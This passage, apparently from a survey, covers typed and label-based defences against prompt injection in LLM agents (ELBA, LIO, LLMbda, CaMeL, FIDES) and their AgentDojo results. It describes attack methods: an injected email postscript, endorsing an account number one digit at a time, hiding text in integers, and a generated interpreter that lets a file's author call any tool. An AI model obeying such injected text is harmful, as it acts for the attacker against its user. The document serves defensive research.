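The second program fails because `writeFile` belongs to IO, not BibIO. Passing the invented text to `appendToBibFile` would fail too, since a String is not a Trusted Bib. In 100 test tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, the ELBA agent wrote 925 citations, none with a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of its 1,002 citations wrong.

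The first program would crash if the search returned nothing, and the types don't prevent this. They also allow the program to pick any paper in DBLP, so an attacker who can influence the model could have it cite an irrelevant paper, or leave out a rival's, without inventing anything. The Trusted type therefore rules out one kind of explicit flow, made-up text in the file, but permits implicit flows, because untrusted data can determine which genuine entry goes in.

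For file access, ELBA uses a type of path that a program can obtain only from a path it already has. A program that tries to read the password file by writing its name as a String fails the type check. A program that starts from a permitted folder and tries to reach a file outside it passes the type check, but ELBA stops it at run time after following any links in the path.

Information-flow labels depend even more on run-time checks. To enforce them, ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library in which every computation carries a current label. Reading data raises this label, as reading an email raises the label of a conversation in the planner loop. At each operation with consequences, LIO compares the current label with the label of the destination. The type system ensures only that all the agent's effects go through LIO. A program that downloads a page from an unknown website and then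 tries to write it to the user's screen passes the type check, but LIO stops it at the second step. The current label covers the choice of later steps as well as copied data, so LIO catches implicit flows that the bibliography policy permits.

LIO also has a counterpart to LLMbda's fork, a function called `toLabeled`. It runs a subcomputation whose label may rise, returns the result in a labelled wrapper, and leaves the outer label unchanged. Alice's main agent could have a subagent read Bob's email and write the reminder, then pass the wrapped text to the sending tool without reading it. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the subagent may use tools, because LIO checks each call against what the subagent has read. The sending tool can apply one policy to the recipient and another to the text. If the tool accepts untrusted text for Bob, the cancellation still goes through.

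A program written by the model can call `agent`, for example to look at the first search result before deciding what to search for next. The inner call is inside a BibIO program, so its result must also have a BibIO type. The outer program can give a subagent a stricter type than its own, but not a looser one. Nested calls let the agent react to what it reads, whereas CaMeL requires the plan first.

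### What the soundness theorem covers

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding a language model to a typed language does not weaken the language's guarantees. More precisely, if a property *P* of tool calls holds for every program of type *t* in the original language *L*, then *P* also holds for every program of type *t* in the extended language, which adds the function `agent`. *P* can concern all the possible sequences of tool calls together, so it need not be checkable on a single run.

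The proof replaces each call to `agent` with an ordinary function that does the same job. Let *n* be the maximum depth to which agents may call further agents. The replacement *a*ₙ works as follows:

- *a*₀ gives up and returns Nothing.
- *a*ₙ₊₁ asks the model for a program. If the program fails the type check, *a*ₙ₊₁ returns Nothing. If it passes, *a*ₙ₊₁ substitutes the functions *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ for the agent calls inside it and runs the result.

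If *L* can query a model, check a program and run it, then each *a*ₙ is an ordinary function in *L* with the right type. Substituting these functions everywhere turns the whole application into an ordinary well-typed program of *L*, and induction on *n* shows that it makes the same tool calls as before. *P* holds for all ordinary programs of that type, so it holds for this one.

The theorem covers the harness as well as the model's code. This addresses Garby and colleagues' criticism that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. ELBA retries only after a failed type check, before any of the rejected program has run. Retries were rare in tests, averaging 0.13 per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs exceeded the limit.

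The proof only carries existing guarantees over to the agent, so a bug in LIO or a wrong type on a tool would affect the agent too. Applying the theorem to the running system also assumes that Haskell's compiler behaves like *L*. A sequence of tool calls doesn't record times, so the theorem gives no protection against those of Dongol's attackers who can see when each step happens. The theorem also models the language model as a fixed function. Zhou and colleagues consider the model's randomness irrelevant to their policies, which is plainly right for the bibliography, where no output may contain an invented entry. Noninterference also requires comparing probabilities, as Garby and colleagues do by treating a random model as a random choice of fixed function.

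### Types that certify an ending

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, uses types for a different purpose. Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file, typically in a format called YAML, which names the model, the tools and a maximum number of steps. λ_A is a typed lambda calculus that gives such files an exact meaning. In it, every query to a language model has the type

Str → Str,

where Str is the type of text. Bob's email with the postscript is a Str, and so is Bob's email without it. The reminder and the cancellation are both Strs too, so these types cannot tell an injected agent from an honest one.

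The theorems concern whether a configuration makes sense. If a well-typed agent finishes, it either returns a value of the right type or stops at a check the developer put there. An agent loop limited to *n* steps ends within *n* steps if every model query and tool call ends. At one cent per query, a loop limited to 20 steps therefore costs at most 20 cents in queries. Liu formalised the calculus in the proof assistant Coq, in 1,519 lines with 42 theorems and no unfinished proofs.

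The written proof of the step bound assumes that the body of a loop calls the loop again at most once per step, as an ordinary agent does. The typing rules, at least on paper, do not enforce this. A body that calls the loop twice has the same type, and with *n* = 20 it could take 2²⁰ − 1 steps, more than a million. The loop would still end, but the 20-cent bound would no longer hold.

Liu turned the semantics into a lint tool, a program that looks for likely mistakes in configurations, and ran it on 835 files from GitHub. It classed 94.1% of them as structurally incomplete, meaning that they lack something λ_A needs to interpret them as programs that end properly. A common example is a tool called *terminate*, which the model can call to signal that it has finished. Without one, an agent in λ_A repeats until it hits the step limit. A file can be incomplete in this sense without being broken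 or insecure. CrewAI, one of the six frameworks in the sample, ends the loop in its own Python code, so its configuration files don't need such a tool. When the lint tool read only the YAML, 54% of its warnings were correct. When it also read the accompanying Python, the figure rose to between 96% and 100% on two smaller samples. The 94.1% thus mostly reflects how developers split an agent's behaviour between configuration files and code, which makes it harder to check agents from their configuration files alone.

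### Checking a plan against a policy

Policies can also be separate from the programming language, as rules that another tool applies to the agent's plan. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer has the model write the whole plan as a structured list of tool calls before any tool runs. For a request to fetch and summarise emails, the plan has three steps: fetch the emails, summarise them and return the summary. The plan is written before the emails are fetched and refers to them only by a variable name, so an instruction injected into an email's postscript cannot add a step.

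The model can still write a harmful plan, for instance by following an instruction in a malicious tool description to copy every summary to an outside address. The harness therefore checks the plan against a policy before running it. In one example, the policy forbids any path from the fetching tool (the source) to the body of an outgoing email (the sink) if the recipient is outside the company. A static analyser (a tool that examines programs without running them) searches the plan for such a path and rejects the plan if it finds one.

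Policies of this kind must specify what should stay unchanged as well as what should change. Meijer imagines a user who wants to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt. The model writes a plan that deletes every file ending in .txt, because that takes a single step. If the specification requires only that the two files be gone, the plan is correct. A verifier rejects it only if the specification adds that all other files must remain. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. For Alice's agent, someone would have to write down everything that a reminder should leave unchanged, including whether the meeting takes place.

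In these examples the harness does the verification, but in the same article Meijer also proposes that the agent supply a formal proof that its plan is safe, so that the harness only has to check the proof. The summary of Meijer's talk *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (2026) says the proofs would use tools such as Lean and Dafny. The summary of a second talk, *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026), describes automatic solvers that compare plans with formalised business rules. Finding a proof may be hard, but an untrustworthy model can do it safely because a wrong proof fails the check.

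*ACE* (2025) addresses agents that use third-party apps, whose developers might be malicious. It first produces an abstract plan from trusted information only, then matches the plan's steps to installed apps. A static analysis checks the resulting plan against the user's information-flow rules. While the plan runs, barriers between the apps limit the data and capabilities each app receives. Planning in two stages presumably prevents an app's description from determining what the agent plans to do, though the description might still affect which app is chosen for each step.

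*Lean4Agent* (2026) tries to check meaning as well as structure. It describes workflows in Lean, whose types can express logical statements, and gives each step a contract specifying what it requires and delivers. Lean can then confirm that the steps fit together before the agent runs. After a run, checks on its record help locate a failed step. All the workflows in the paper's experiments passed an existing structural checker but performed quite differently, which suggests that structural checks alone miss much of what affects performance.

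However, a contract about a language model is an assumption. Lean can prove that if the summarising step returns a faithful summary, then the final report is based on one, but it cannot prove that the summary is faithful. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which builds on the same framework, uses Lean or Python code to check conditions that code can decide, and a language model to judge those that require interpretation. Deciding whether a message to Bob is a faithful reminder requires interpretation, and a judge that reads the message is exposed to any text the attacker has put in it.

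One way around this is to constrain the outcome and ignore the reasons for it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* starts from a human expert's description of the things and processes in a field such as healthcare billing. This description supplies invariants, which are statements that must always be true. Agents can only propose changes, and a central component made of ordinary code accepts a change if every invariant would still hold. Suppose a system has a budget of $100,000, and two agents without access to each other's plans propose to spend $45,000 and $60,000. The two payments together would exceed the budget, so the component accepts one and refuses the other.

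The paper uses the typed lambda calculus to prove that the invariants hold for any proposals, including those that result from prompt injection. The proof needs no labels because it doesn't depend on who influenced a proposal. It guarantees only the invariants, however, so an injected agent could still spend the $45,000 on the wrong thing. The paper explicitly excludes badly chosen invariants from its threat model.

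### Before the run or during it

A static check finds a violation before the program runs, so the harness can discard the program and ask for another without having to undo anything. A run-time check may stop an agent halfway, for example after it has deleted Alice's old appointment but before it has sent the new invitation. Stopping can also reveal information, as in the earlier example where the program halts only if Alice is busy. A compiler that rejects such a program does so whether she is busy or free. The advantage is smaller for agents that write code in stages, because a static check of the second program happens after the first has run.

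Labels that depend on data are better suited to checking at run time. In Microsoft's sales example, one email may go to Priya and the other to Marco, and the harness can't determine this until the emails arrive. LIO attaches the actual label to each email and compares it with the actual recipient. TACIT's Classified type can't express this difference, so it protects both emails in the same way. Meijer's policy about outside recipients has a similar problem if the plan takes Bob's address from an email, because the analyser then has no address to examine. It must either reject the plan, which blocks some harmless ones, or leave a check for run time. Meijer expects to need such checks, much as Java verifies a program in advance but still tests every array index as the program runs. More expressive types can allow more to be checked in advance, and Zhou and colleagues suggest extending ELBA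 with refinement types, which attach a logical condition to an ordinary type.

Both approaches depend on the tools and on whoever described them. If a tool that contacts the internet has a pure type, TACIT's compiler will let it run on Alice's calendar, just as a run-time monitor will pass Bob's email if the mailbox labels it trusted. TACIT's `chat` tool, which lets a local model read classified text, depends on this kind of trust. The types treat the model as a pure function, but only its operator can ensure that it keeps no record of one query for the next. A static system also depends on its compiler, which is a very large program, and on every library module that somebody has declared safe by hand. A run-time system depends on its interpreter or monitor, which can be far smaller. Garby and colleagues could verify LLMbda's interpreter because it is small, but nobody has done the same for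 the Scala or Haskell compiler. ELBA needs both the compiler, to keep the agent's effects inside LIO, and LIO, to check the labels.

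## Letting untrusted data decide something

Alice may want an email to affect what her agent does. She might ask the agent to tag each reply with the topic of the message it answers, add a meeting to her calendar if someone proposes one, or fix a bug a customer reported. In each case the right action depends on text from someone else. Under noninterference, such text cannot change any trusted result, so a tool that requires trusted arguments will reject any argument that depends on that text.

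Some programs therefore need an exception called endorsement, which deliberately relabels untrusted data as trusted. Its counterpart for secrets, declassification, relabels secret data as public. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, explain that programming languages added both because noninterference is too inflexible for realistic applications. Defining what security remains once a program uses them has been much harder.

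### Endorsing a category

In an example from Garby and colleagues, an LLMbda agent answers an email and uses the email's category as the subject of its reply. The agent asks a quarantined model to pick a category from a fixed set. The answer is untrusted because it depends on the email, but the sending tool requires a trusted subject and body. The program therefore ensures that the answer is a category from the set and then endorses it. In a sample run, the agent queued a message to Bob with the subject "general" and the body "Acknowledged."

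The expression **endorse** ℓ *v* returns the value of *v* unchanged, with the label

*pc* ⊔ (integrity of ℓ, confidentiality of *v*).

The programmer chooses ℓ, so here the integrity part becomes trusted. The confidentiality part still comes from the value. If the email were private, endorsing its category would turn (untrusted, secret) into (trusted, secret), and a policy about who may read the reply would still apply. The program-counter label *pc* makes no difference in this example because the current branch does not depend on untrusted data.

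An attacker who writes the email can now influence a trusted subject line, but only by getting the quarantined model to pick a different category. FIDES, the planner by Costa and colleagues, can make a similar exception if its policy lets through untrusted values whose type has few enough possible values. Garby and colleagues object that it is then impossible to tell an intended exception from a real leak on a given run. In LLMbda, a program has to use the word **endorse** wherever it makes an exception, so a reviewer can find every one.

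### How much a choice can carry

The case for endorsing a category rests on capacity. A choice among *n* values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight categories carries three. FIDES builds this idea into its labels by ordering types according to how much information they can hold:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

When the planner queries the quarantined model, it can specify the type of the answer, and constrained decoding prevents the model from generating anything else. The type then becomes part of the answer's label, as in ((untrusted, public), bool). A policy can allow a consequential call that depends on an untrusted Boolean while refusing one that depends on an untrusted string. The planner might also use an enum, a choice from a fixed list, to let an email determine which of three tasks to perform: scheduling a meeting,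 sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message. That choice carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

Small choices add up, however. If an agent chooses among eight categories in each of 20 rounds, the attacker can influence up to 20 × 3 = 60 bits, or 8²⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸ different sequences. The harm depends on what the program does with the answers. Wrong tags on 20 replies are a nuisance. But suppose a program needs a 16-digit account number from an invoice and asks the quarantined model for one digit at a time. Each answer has only ten possible values, or about 3.3 bits, so it passes as a small choice. After 16 endorsements, the program has a trusted account number of about 53 bits, and the attacker may have chosen every digit.

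FIDES's labels cannot record the number of these bits. Joining a label with itself gives the same label, so a conversation has the same label after 20 yes-or-no answers from an untrusted source as after the first. The harness would need a separate counter to limit the total.

Limiting the total number of bits that untrusted data can supply doesn't make every decision safe either. Suppose Alice tells her agent to remind Bob of the meeting if he is still coming and to cancel it if he isn't. The planner writes both messages in advance, and the quarantined model supplies only one bit, a yes or no. The attacker's postscript about a family emergency changes that answer from yes to no, and the agent sends the cancellation.

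The AgentDojo task of changing a password if a transaction looks suspicious can go wrong in the same way. If a thief labels a transfer "monthly rent" and the model answers "no" when asked whether it looks suspicious, the password stays the same and the thief can keep using it. A Boolean can't carry new instructions to the planner, but counting bits only measures how many outcomes the attacker can choose between, and one of two outcomes can still be very bad.

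### Passing numbers instead of text

Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* tests the idea on tasks in which the privileged agent needs some information from untrusted text. The quarantined agent may send it only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and enums, or short collections of these. The main argument is that an instruction needs free text, and these types can't contain any except phrases the developer has already approved.

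The study compares an ordinary agent with a protected one on three jobs. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the ordinary agent. The completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| Job and model | What the quarantined agent passes on | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
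| Scheduling, GPT-4o | Time slots suggested by the other party | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Fixing bugs, GPT-5.2 | Categories, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The defence caused no measurable loss in the first two jobs, but the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. The paper attributes this to losing the detail that people put into bug reports in ordinary language. Its design recovers a little of that detail. A planner that has never read the report drafts three repair plans, and a judge that has read it returns only the number of the best one, which adds another 1.6 bits of information.

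A type whose form excludes text may still have the capacity to encode it. The two scores for a review have only 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations, or just under seven bits, but an integer of unlimited size can encode any text. A 40-character sentence fits into fewer than 100 digits. The privileged model probably wouldn't decode such a number and obey it, but this isn't guaranteed. The paper limits the length of arrays to prevent such decoding attacks, and the same reasoning suggests limiting the range of integers.

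The zeros in the last column also come from a limited set of attacks. The injections told the agent to leave a product page, reveal the user's calendar or create an unrelated file. None of them tried to make the quarantined agent report misleading values. The paper excludes such deception from its threat model but acknowledges that it can do harm. For example, a malicious bug report could use valid integers to send the privileged agent to the wrong lines of the wrong file.

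The shopping agent is better protected because it uses the median score across reviews. One dishonest review out of many will usually move the median little, even if the attacker controls both of its scores. An attacker who can post most of the reviews can still set the median.

### Endorsement inside generated code

In all these examples, a developer or a trusted planner decides what to endorse. But LLMbda programs can run code that a language model writes, and the model might write **endorse** because an injected prompt told it to. The program-counter label in the endorsement rule deals with this. Code that comes out of a conversation containing Bob's email runs with an untrusted one. Suppose this code tries to endorse some public text from a web page. The result has the label

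(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, public) = (untrusted, public).

The endorsement runs but has no effect, so the parser doesn't need to search generated code for it. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar result for secrets, in a language where declassification in an untrusted environment has no effect.

This rule affects how one has to write a check on the endorsed value. The obvious program tests whether the category is in the permitted set and endorses it if so. But the test reads an untrusted value, so everything inside the branch has an untrusted program-counter label, and the endorsement does nothing. Garby and colleagues therefore define a wrapper, `bounded_endorse`, that endorses first and tests afterwards. In simplified form, with three categories:

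```
bounded_endorse(v):
    w = endorse trusted v
    if w is "billing", "meeting" or "general":  return w
    otherwise:                                  return v
```

The trusted copy *w* leaves the wrapper only if it is one of the permitted categories. Otherwise the program gets back the original *v*, which is still untrusted, and the sending tool will refuse it. The developer has to fix the set in advance, since an attacker who could add to it could endorse anything. (A refusal is arguably one more outcome that the attacker can cause, so a careful count for eight categories might be log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits instead of 3.)

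### How one endorsement can lead to others

The program-counter label protects the computation only while the attacker's text is still labelled untrusted. A program loses this protection if it endorses the whole of Bob's email, perhaps because it needs a date from it, and then adds the email to the planning conversation.

1. The email is now labelled trusted, so the conversation stays trusted.
2. The model reads the attacker's postscript and writes the code it asks for.
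3. That code runs with a trusted program-counter label.
4. Any endorsement in the code therefore takes full effect. The code can relabel an account number from the attacker's website as trusted and give it to the payment tool.

After one careless endorsement, the attacker can make more. Garby and colleagues prevent this by marking endorsed values with an *E* in the integrity part of their labels. Generated code may no longer contain **endorse** and has to call a wrapper, `robust_endorse`, instead. The wrapper stops the program if the value already has the mark. Otherwise, it endorses the value and adds the mark.

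Labels combine only by joins, so a value that gets the mark never loses it. In the example, the endorsed email passes the mark to the conversation, and so to everything the generated code computes, including the attacker's account number. When the code tries to endorse that number at step 4, the program stops.

The wrapper can't skip the endorsement and carry on, because it would have to branch on the result of a label test. That would make the program-counter label untrusted and disable legitimate endorsements as well. Developers also have to update their tools' checks, because a check written before the mark existed will reject an endorsed value. They might leave a few checks as they are. A payment tool with the old check would accept a recipient that Alice typed but not one that a program endorsed.

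The mark doesn't prevent the digit-by-digit trick, which endorses 16 fresh digits once each and then joins them. A program that needs protection from both problems needs the mark and a limit on the total, but some requests can't satisfy both. For example, the Randori agent endorses account numbers and amounts that it reads from files. `robust_endorse` would allow this because each value is endorsed only once, but `bounded_endorse` would not, because no short list contains every account number that Alice might need to pay. The reason to trust the number is that she asked the agent to pay the bill in that file.

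### Robust declassification

Researchers had already met the same problem with secrets. Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust declassification*, introduced a property for systems that release some secrets on purpose. Attackers may learn what the system releases, but they must not be able to affect whether it releases anything or what it releases. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate this with a program of one line:

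```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

In Alice's case, *z* might hold the hours when she is free, *y* the reply to an email, and *x* whether she has agreed to share her hours. An attacker who can change *x* can trigger the release, and one who can copy Alice's medical notes into *z* can make the program release those instead. If the attacker can do neither, the declassification is robust, although the program still violates noninterference. An attacker who interferes then learns no more than one who only watches. This makes the program much easier to review, because the reviewer only has to check that it releases the right things when nobody attacks it.

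Costa and colleagues point out that their policy of allowing consequential calls only when they are trusted prevents an injected prompt from triggering the release of a secret. If a harness applied this policy without the separate confidentiality policy, a call could still send a secret to an outsider, but only if trusted data alone had led to the call.

Robustness can be too strict as well. If Alice wants her agent to tell anyone who asks when she is free, a stranger's email has to be able to decide whether the agent releases her free hours. Myers and colleagues therefore add endorsement to their language and prove a weaker property, qualified robustness, which gives untrusted data limited influence over what the program releases. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) explains that enforcing the original property would require banning endorsement, since endorsed data may influence a later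 declassification. The paper's own definition therefore constrains the attacker's influence only up to the first endorsement.

The endorsed mark is an attempt to do something similar for integrity. Garby and colleagues call the goal robust endorsement, but they don't yet have a formal definition of it. The difficulty is that two programs can compute the same result and still differ in robustness. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ are untrusted:

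```
A:  if (endorse trusted u1) then (endorse trusted u2) else {}
B:  endorse trusted (if u1 then u2 else {})
```

A and B return the same value with the same label, but in A the attacker's *u*₁ determines whether the second endorsement happens, while B always makes exactly one. `robust_endorse` would stop A at its second endorsement and let B run. A definition based only on final results could not distinguish the two, so one that does would have to treat each endorsement as an observable event.

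One candidate definition, based on knowledge, allows someone who observes only trusted data to learn something new only when the program endorses a value. Garby and colleagues believe that this fails for programs that make random choices. For example, a program might endorse a message encrypted with a random key. The observer learns nothing from the encrypted text at that moment. If the program releases the key later, the observer can decrypt the message, and so learns something at a step when the program endorses nothing. Garby and colleagues leave a suitable definition to future work.

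### What remains guaranteed

For programs that never use **endorse**, the main theorem about LLMbda guarantees both integrity and confidentiality. A second theorem, which Garby and colleagues call insulated noninterference and have also checked in Lean, covers programs that do use **endorse**. It concerns an outsider who can read every public value, trusted or not. If a program runs twice with the same public data, including the same text from the attacker, and only the secrets differ, the results this outsider can read have compatible distributions, in the sense defined earlier. This holds whatever text the attacker chooses and whatever endorsements the program makes.

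Alice's calendar therefore stays secret even if the attacker tricks the agent into endorsing something, except for what an outsider can learn when a program fails to finish. This guarantee depends on LLMbda's endorsement rule keeping the confidentiality part of the value's original label. If the rule used the whole target label instead, a program could publish Alice's password by endorsing it with the target (trusted, public).

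The theorem also depends on how the developer divides labels into integrity and confidentiality. Garby and colleagues allow any division into two independent parts. If the developer counts the entire label as integrity, **endorse** can relabel anything and the theorem guarantees nothing. If the integrity part is empty, **endorse** does nothing and the theorem is ordinary noninterference. Exchanging the two parts turns endorsement into declassification, and the theorem then protects integrity no matter what the program declassifies. Each version protects only the part of the label that the program does not change, so an agent that endorses Bob's request and then declassifies Alice's free hours in response also needs some form of robustness.

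For integrity, the theorem guarantees nothing once a program endorses untrusted data. Alice's concern is whether two runs that differ only in Bob's email look the same to someone who sees only trusted results. If the agent endorses a category, the trusted subject might be "billing" in one run and "meeting" in the other, so noninterference fails, as the programmer intended. But a program that endorses the entire email, including the postscript, also satisfies the insulated theorem. To distinguish these programs, a theorem would have to limit how much information the attacker can pass through endorsement. Garby and colleagues expect `bounded_endorse` to let through at most log₂ *n* bits each time, but they leave proving a formal bound to future work.

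## What enforcement blocks and what it costs in tests

Every policy described so far blocks some actions that Alice wants as well as actions that an attacker wants. No theorem gives the proportions, because they depend on what people ask agents to do and how well a model works under the restrictions. So researchers run agents on simulated tasks and measure the share of planted attacks that succeed and the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes, which the papers call utility.

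### How AgentDojo works

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, published in 2024 by a team that included some of CaMeL's later designers. Its four suites simulate an office workspace, a travel service, a bank account and a Slack workspace. Each suite contains user tasks, such as reading a file and making the payment it describes, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending money elsewhere. Costa and colleagues counted 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in the version they used.

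Security tests pair every user task with every injection task in the same suite. For each pair, the tester places instructions to carry out the attacker's goal where the agent will read them, then runs the agent. The banking suite has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, or 144 pairs, and the Slack suite has 21 and 5, or 105 pairs.

Short functions written for each task check whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted, but these functions can misjudge either result. One counts an attack as successful if the agent asks to invite the attacker to Slack, even if the harness refuses the request. User tasks can also be wrongly counted as completed. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that never shows the model any untrusted text. By their classification, no travel task can be done that way, yet the planner scored 43% on the travel suite with GPT-4o. Some of those points came from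 guesses, such as recommending a highly rated hotel without having read the ratings. With OpenAI's o1, the score was 2%. Differences of a few points between agents therefore mean little.

The attacks are fixed templates, and nobody adapted them to the defences in this section. Costa and colleagues chose the template that worked best against GPT-4o. It names the agent's tools and tells the model to call them, which suits an attack on a model that reads the text and can call tools. An attacker facing FIDES would do better to mislead the quarantined model, for example about an account number, but the template doesn't attempt that.

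### FIDES on four suites

With GPT-4o in 2025, AgentDojo counted 160 successful attacks on the basic planner. Costa and colleagues rejected eight after reading the records, leaving 152. They describe this as almost all of the attacks, which can't be right if their suites contained the same pairs as in later papers. Banking and Slack alone would then have 249 pairs, and only 108 of those attacks succeeded. With policy checks on, neither the basic planner nor FIDES let any real attack through.

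With the checks off, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because the model could still reveal untrusted text to itself and act on it. That is no better than Tool Filter, a simple heuristic that let 20 through. Tool Filter asks the model at the start which tools it will need and removes the others. So hiding text from the planner prevented most of the attacks, and the checks stopped the rest.

The policies in this test were looser than those in the paper's theory. For payments, the harness checked the label on the choice of tool but not the labels on the arguments. An agent could have the quarantined model extract an account number from an untrusted invoice and then pay that account. An attacker could therefore steal money with a forged invoice without violating the policy, and the test's result of zero doesn't cover that attack.

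The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when nobody attacks. The first figure in each pair is for GPT-4o and the second for o1. The last column averages the four suites.

| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 / 70.0 | 70.0 / 82.0 | 98.8 / 96.2 | 93.3 / 87.6 | 84.3 / 84.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 / 77.5 | 50.0 / 75.0 | 65.0 / 78.8 | 63.8 / 79.0 | 60.6 / 77.6 |
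| Basic, with checks | 37.0 / 48.0 | 73.0 / 75.0 | 37.5 / 37.5 | 20.0 / 17.1 | 41.9 / 44.4 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 / 64.5 | 41.0 / 68.0 | 52.5 / 56.2 | 47.6 / 54.3 | 50.0 / 60.8 |

In the paper's introduction, the drop from using FIDES without policy checks is given as 6.3%, with no model named. The results section also gives 23.7%. Both figures are differences in percentage points between the first two rows. The 23.7 is for GPT-4o (84.3 − 60.6), and the 6.3, apart from rounding, is for o1 (84.0 − 77.6).

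Neither figure measures the full loss in performance from security, since an agent without checks has no guarantee. The drop from the first row to the last is 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. The difference between the models suggests that much of the loss came from GPT-4o's errors with variable names, which newer models may well no longer make.

However good the model is, some tasks will still fail because the policy is meant to refuse them. Many banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to follow a file's instructions. If FIDES completed every data-independent task and no others, it would score about 56% on banking and 57% on Slack. With o1 it scored 56.2% and 54.3%, so it had almost no room for improvement on those suites. On the workspace and travel suites, completing only the data-independent tasks would give a score of 90% or more, and FIDES was well below that. The tasks that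 FIDES completes are not always the expected ones, as the password change described earlier shows.

Attacks also narrow the gap between the two planners. With GPT-4o, the basic planner without checks fell from completing an average of 84% of tasks to 72%, because injected prompts distracted it from the user's request. FIDES with checks stayed at 50%.

### Randori and CaMeL on the banking suite

In July 2026, Garby and colleagues reported tests of Randori, their LLMbda agent, on only the banking suite. They ran each task and each task-attack pair three times with three models. They also ran CaMeL on two of those models, with its policy checks off and on. Some CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so CaMeL's totals in the last column are smaller.

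| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, no checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
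| CaMeL, no checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, with checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, with checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The full version of Randori let through 2 attacks in 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without enforcement, and about twice as many as CaMeL did with it.

These tests can only roughly compare how many tasks Randori and CaMeL without checks complete. The 48 runs are 16 tasks repeated three times, and an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the runs aren't 48 independent observations. Garby and colleagues therefore average the three runs of each task and calculate a 95% confidence interval from the 16 averages. With GPT-5.2, Randori completes 75% ± 18.9 (56% to 94%) and CaMeL without checks completes 66.7% ± 23.4 (43% to 90%), so the tests could easily miss a real difference of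 ten or fifteen points in either direction. Even the interval for CaMeL with checks, 37.5% ± 26.6, overlaps slightly with Randori's, although comparing the two task by task would be more sensitive than comparing separate intervals.

Randori also had an advantage that the intervals don't reflect, because one stated purpose of the case study was to let the benchmark's tasks guide the development of LLMbda. But LLMbda code was new to the models, while CaMeL's plans look like Python.

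Three of the 16 tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, which the sending tools block unless the program endorses what it read. Removing endorsement reduced the number of completed runs by six with Qwen3.7-plus and by five with MiMo-v2.5. The loss could hardly have exceeded nine runs, and two of the three tasks were difficult even with endorsement. Nobody ran GPT-5.2 without endorsement. The two attacks that succeeded against it involved the same pair of task and attack, in which the user asks the agent to make the payment described in a file and the attacker has replaced the file. Garby and colleagues say that Randori blocks this attack when it can't endorse the file's contents.

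### Attacks that never reach a check

Randori and CaMeL write their plan before they read untrusted data, so an injection can't add a payment to a plan that only summarises transactions, regardless of how the data is labelled. A low attack rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the labels blocked any attacks.

Garby and colleagues therefore sorted the 144 banking pairs into two categories. In 97 of them, about two-thirds, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so these pairs test the architecture. In the other 47, the attack could plausibly succeed using only what the plan includes, so the label checks have to stop it. Both of Randori's failures occurred in its 423 runs on these 47 pairs.

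For a perfect score on *n* pairs, the lower end of their confidence interval is *n*/(*n* + 1.96²). With 47 pairs this is 92.4%, so a perfect score is still consistent with up to 7.6% of similar attacks getting through. The calculation also treats the pairs as a random sample of attacks, but a real attacker looks for the ones that work.

The CaMeL runs suggest that even the 47 pairs are an easy test. With CaMeL's checks off, the attacks still failed in all 141 runs with GPT-5.2 and in 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5, so enforcement could have made a difference in only three of the 282 runs. In the others, presumably, the quarantined model did not follow the injection or the planted text never reached an argument that mattered.

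CaMeL's architecture alone, without its checks, let through two attacks from the supposedly safe group of 97. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the model wrote a small interpreter with a branch for every tool. This plan was complete before the agent read the file, as the design requires, but it let the file's author call any tool. With its checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack that ran to completion.

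### Forcing the model to obey

The benchmark's attacks are even less informative with more recent models. Zhou and colleagues tested CaMeL and their own Haskell library, ELBA, on the Slack suite with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. Both systems resisted all 105 pairs with every model and in all three attack formats, even with policies off. These models recognise well-known attack templates, so the result doesn't show that they would resist a determined attacker. Zhou and colleagues mention GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI, which consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

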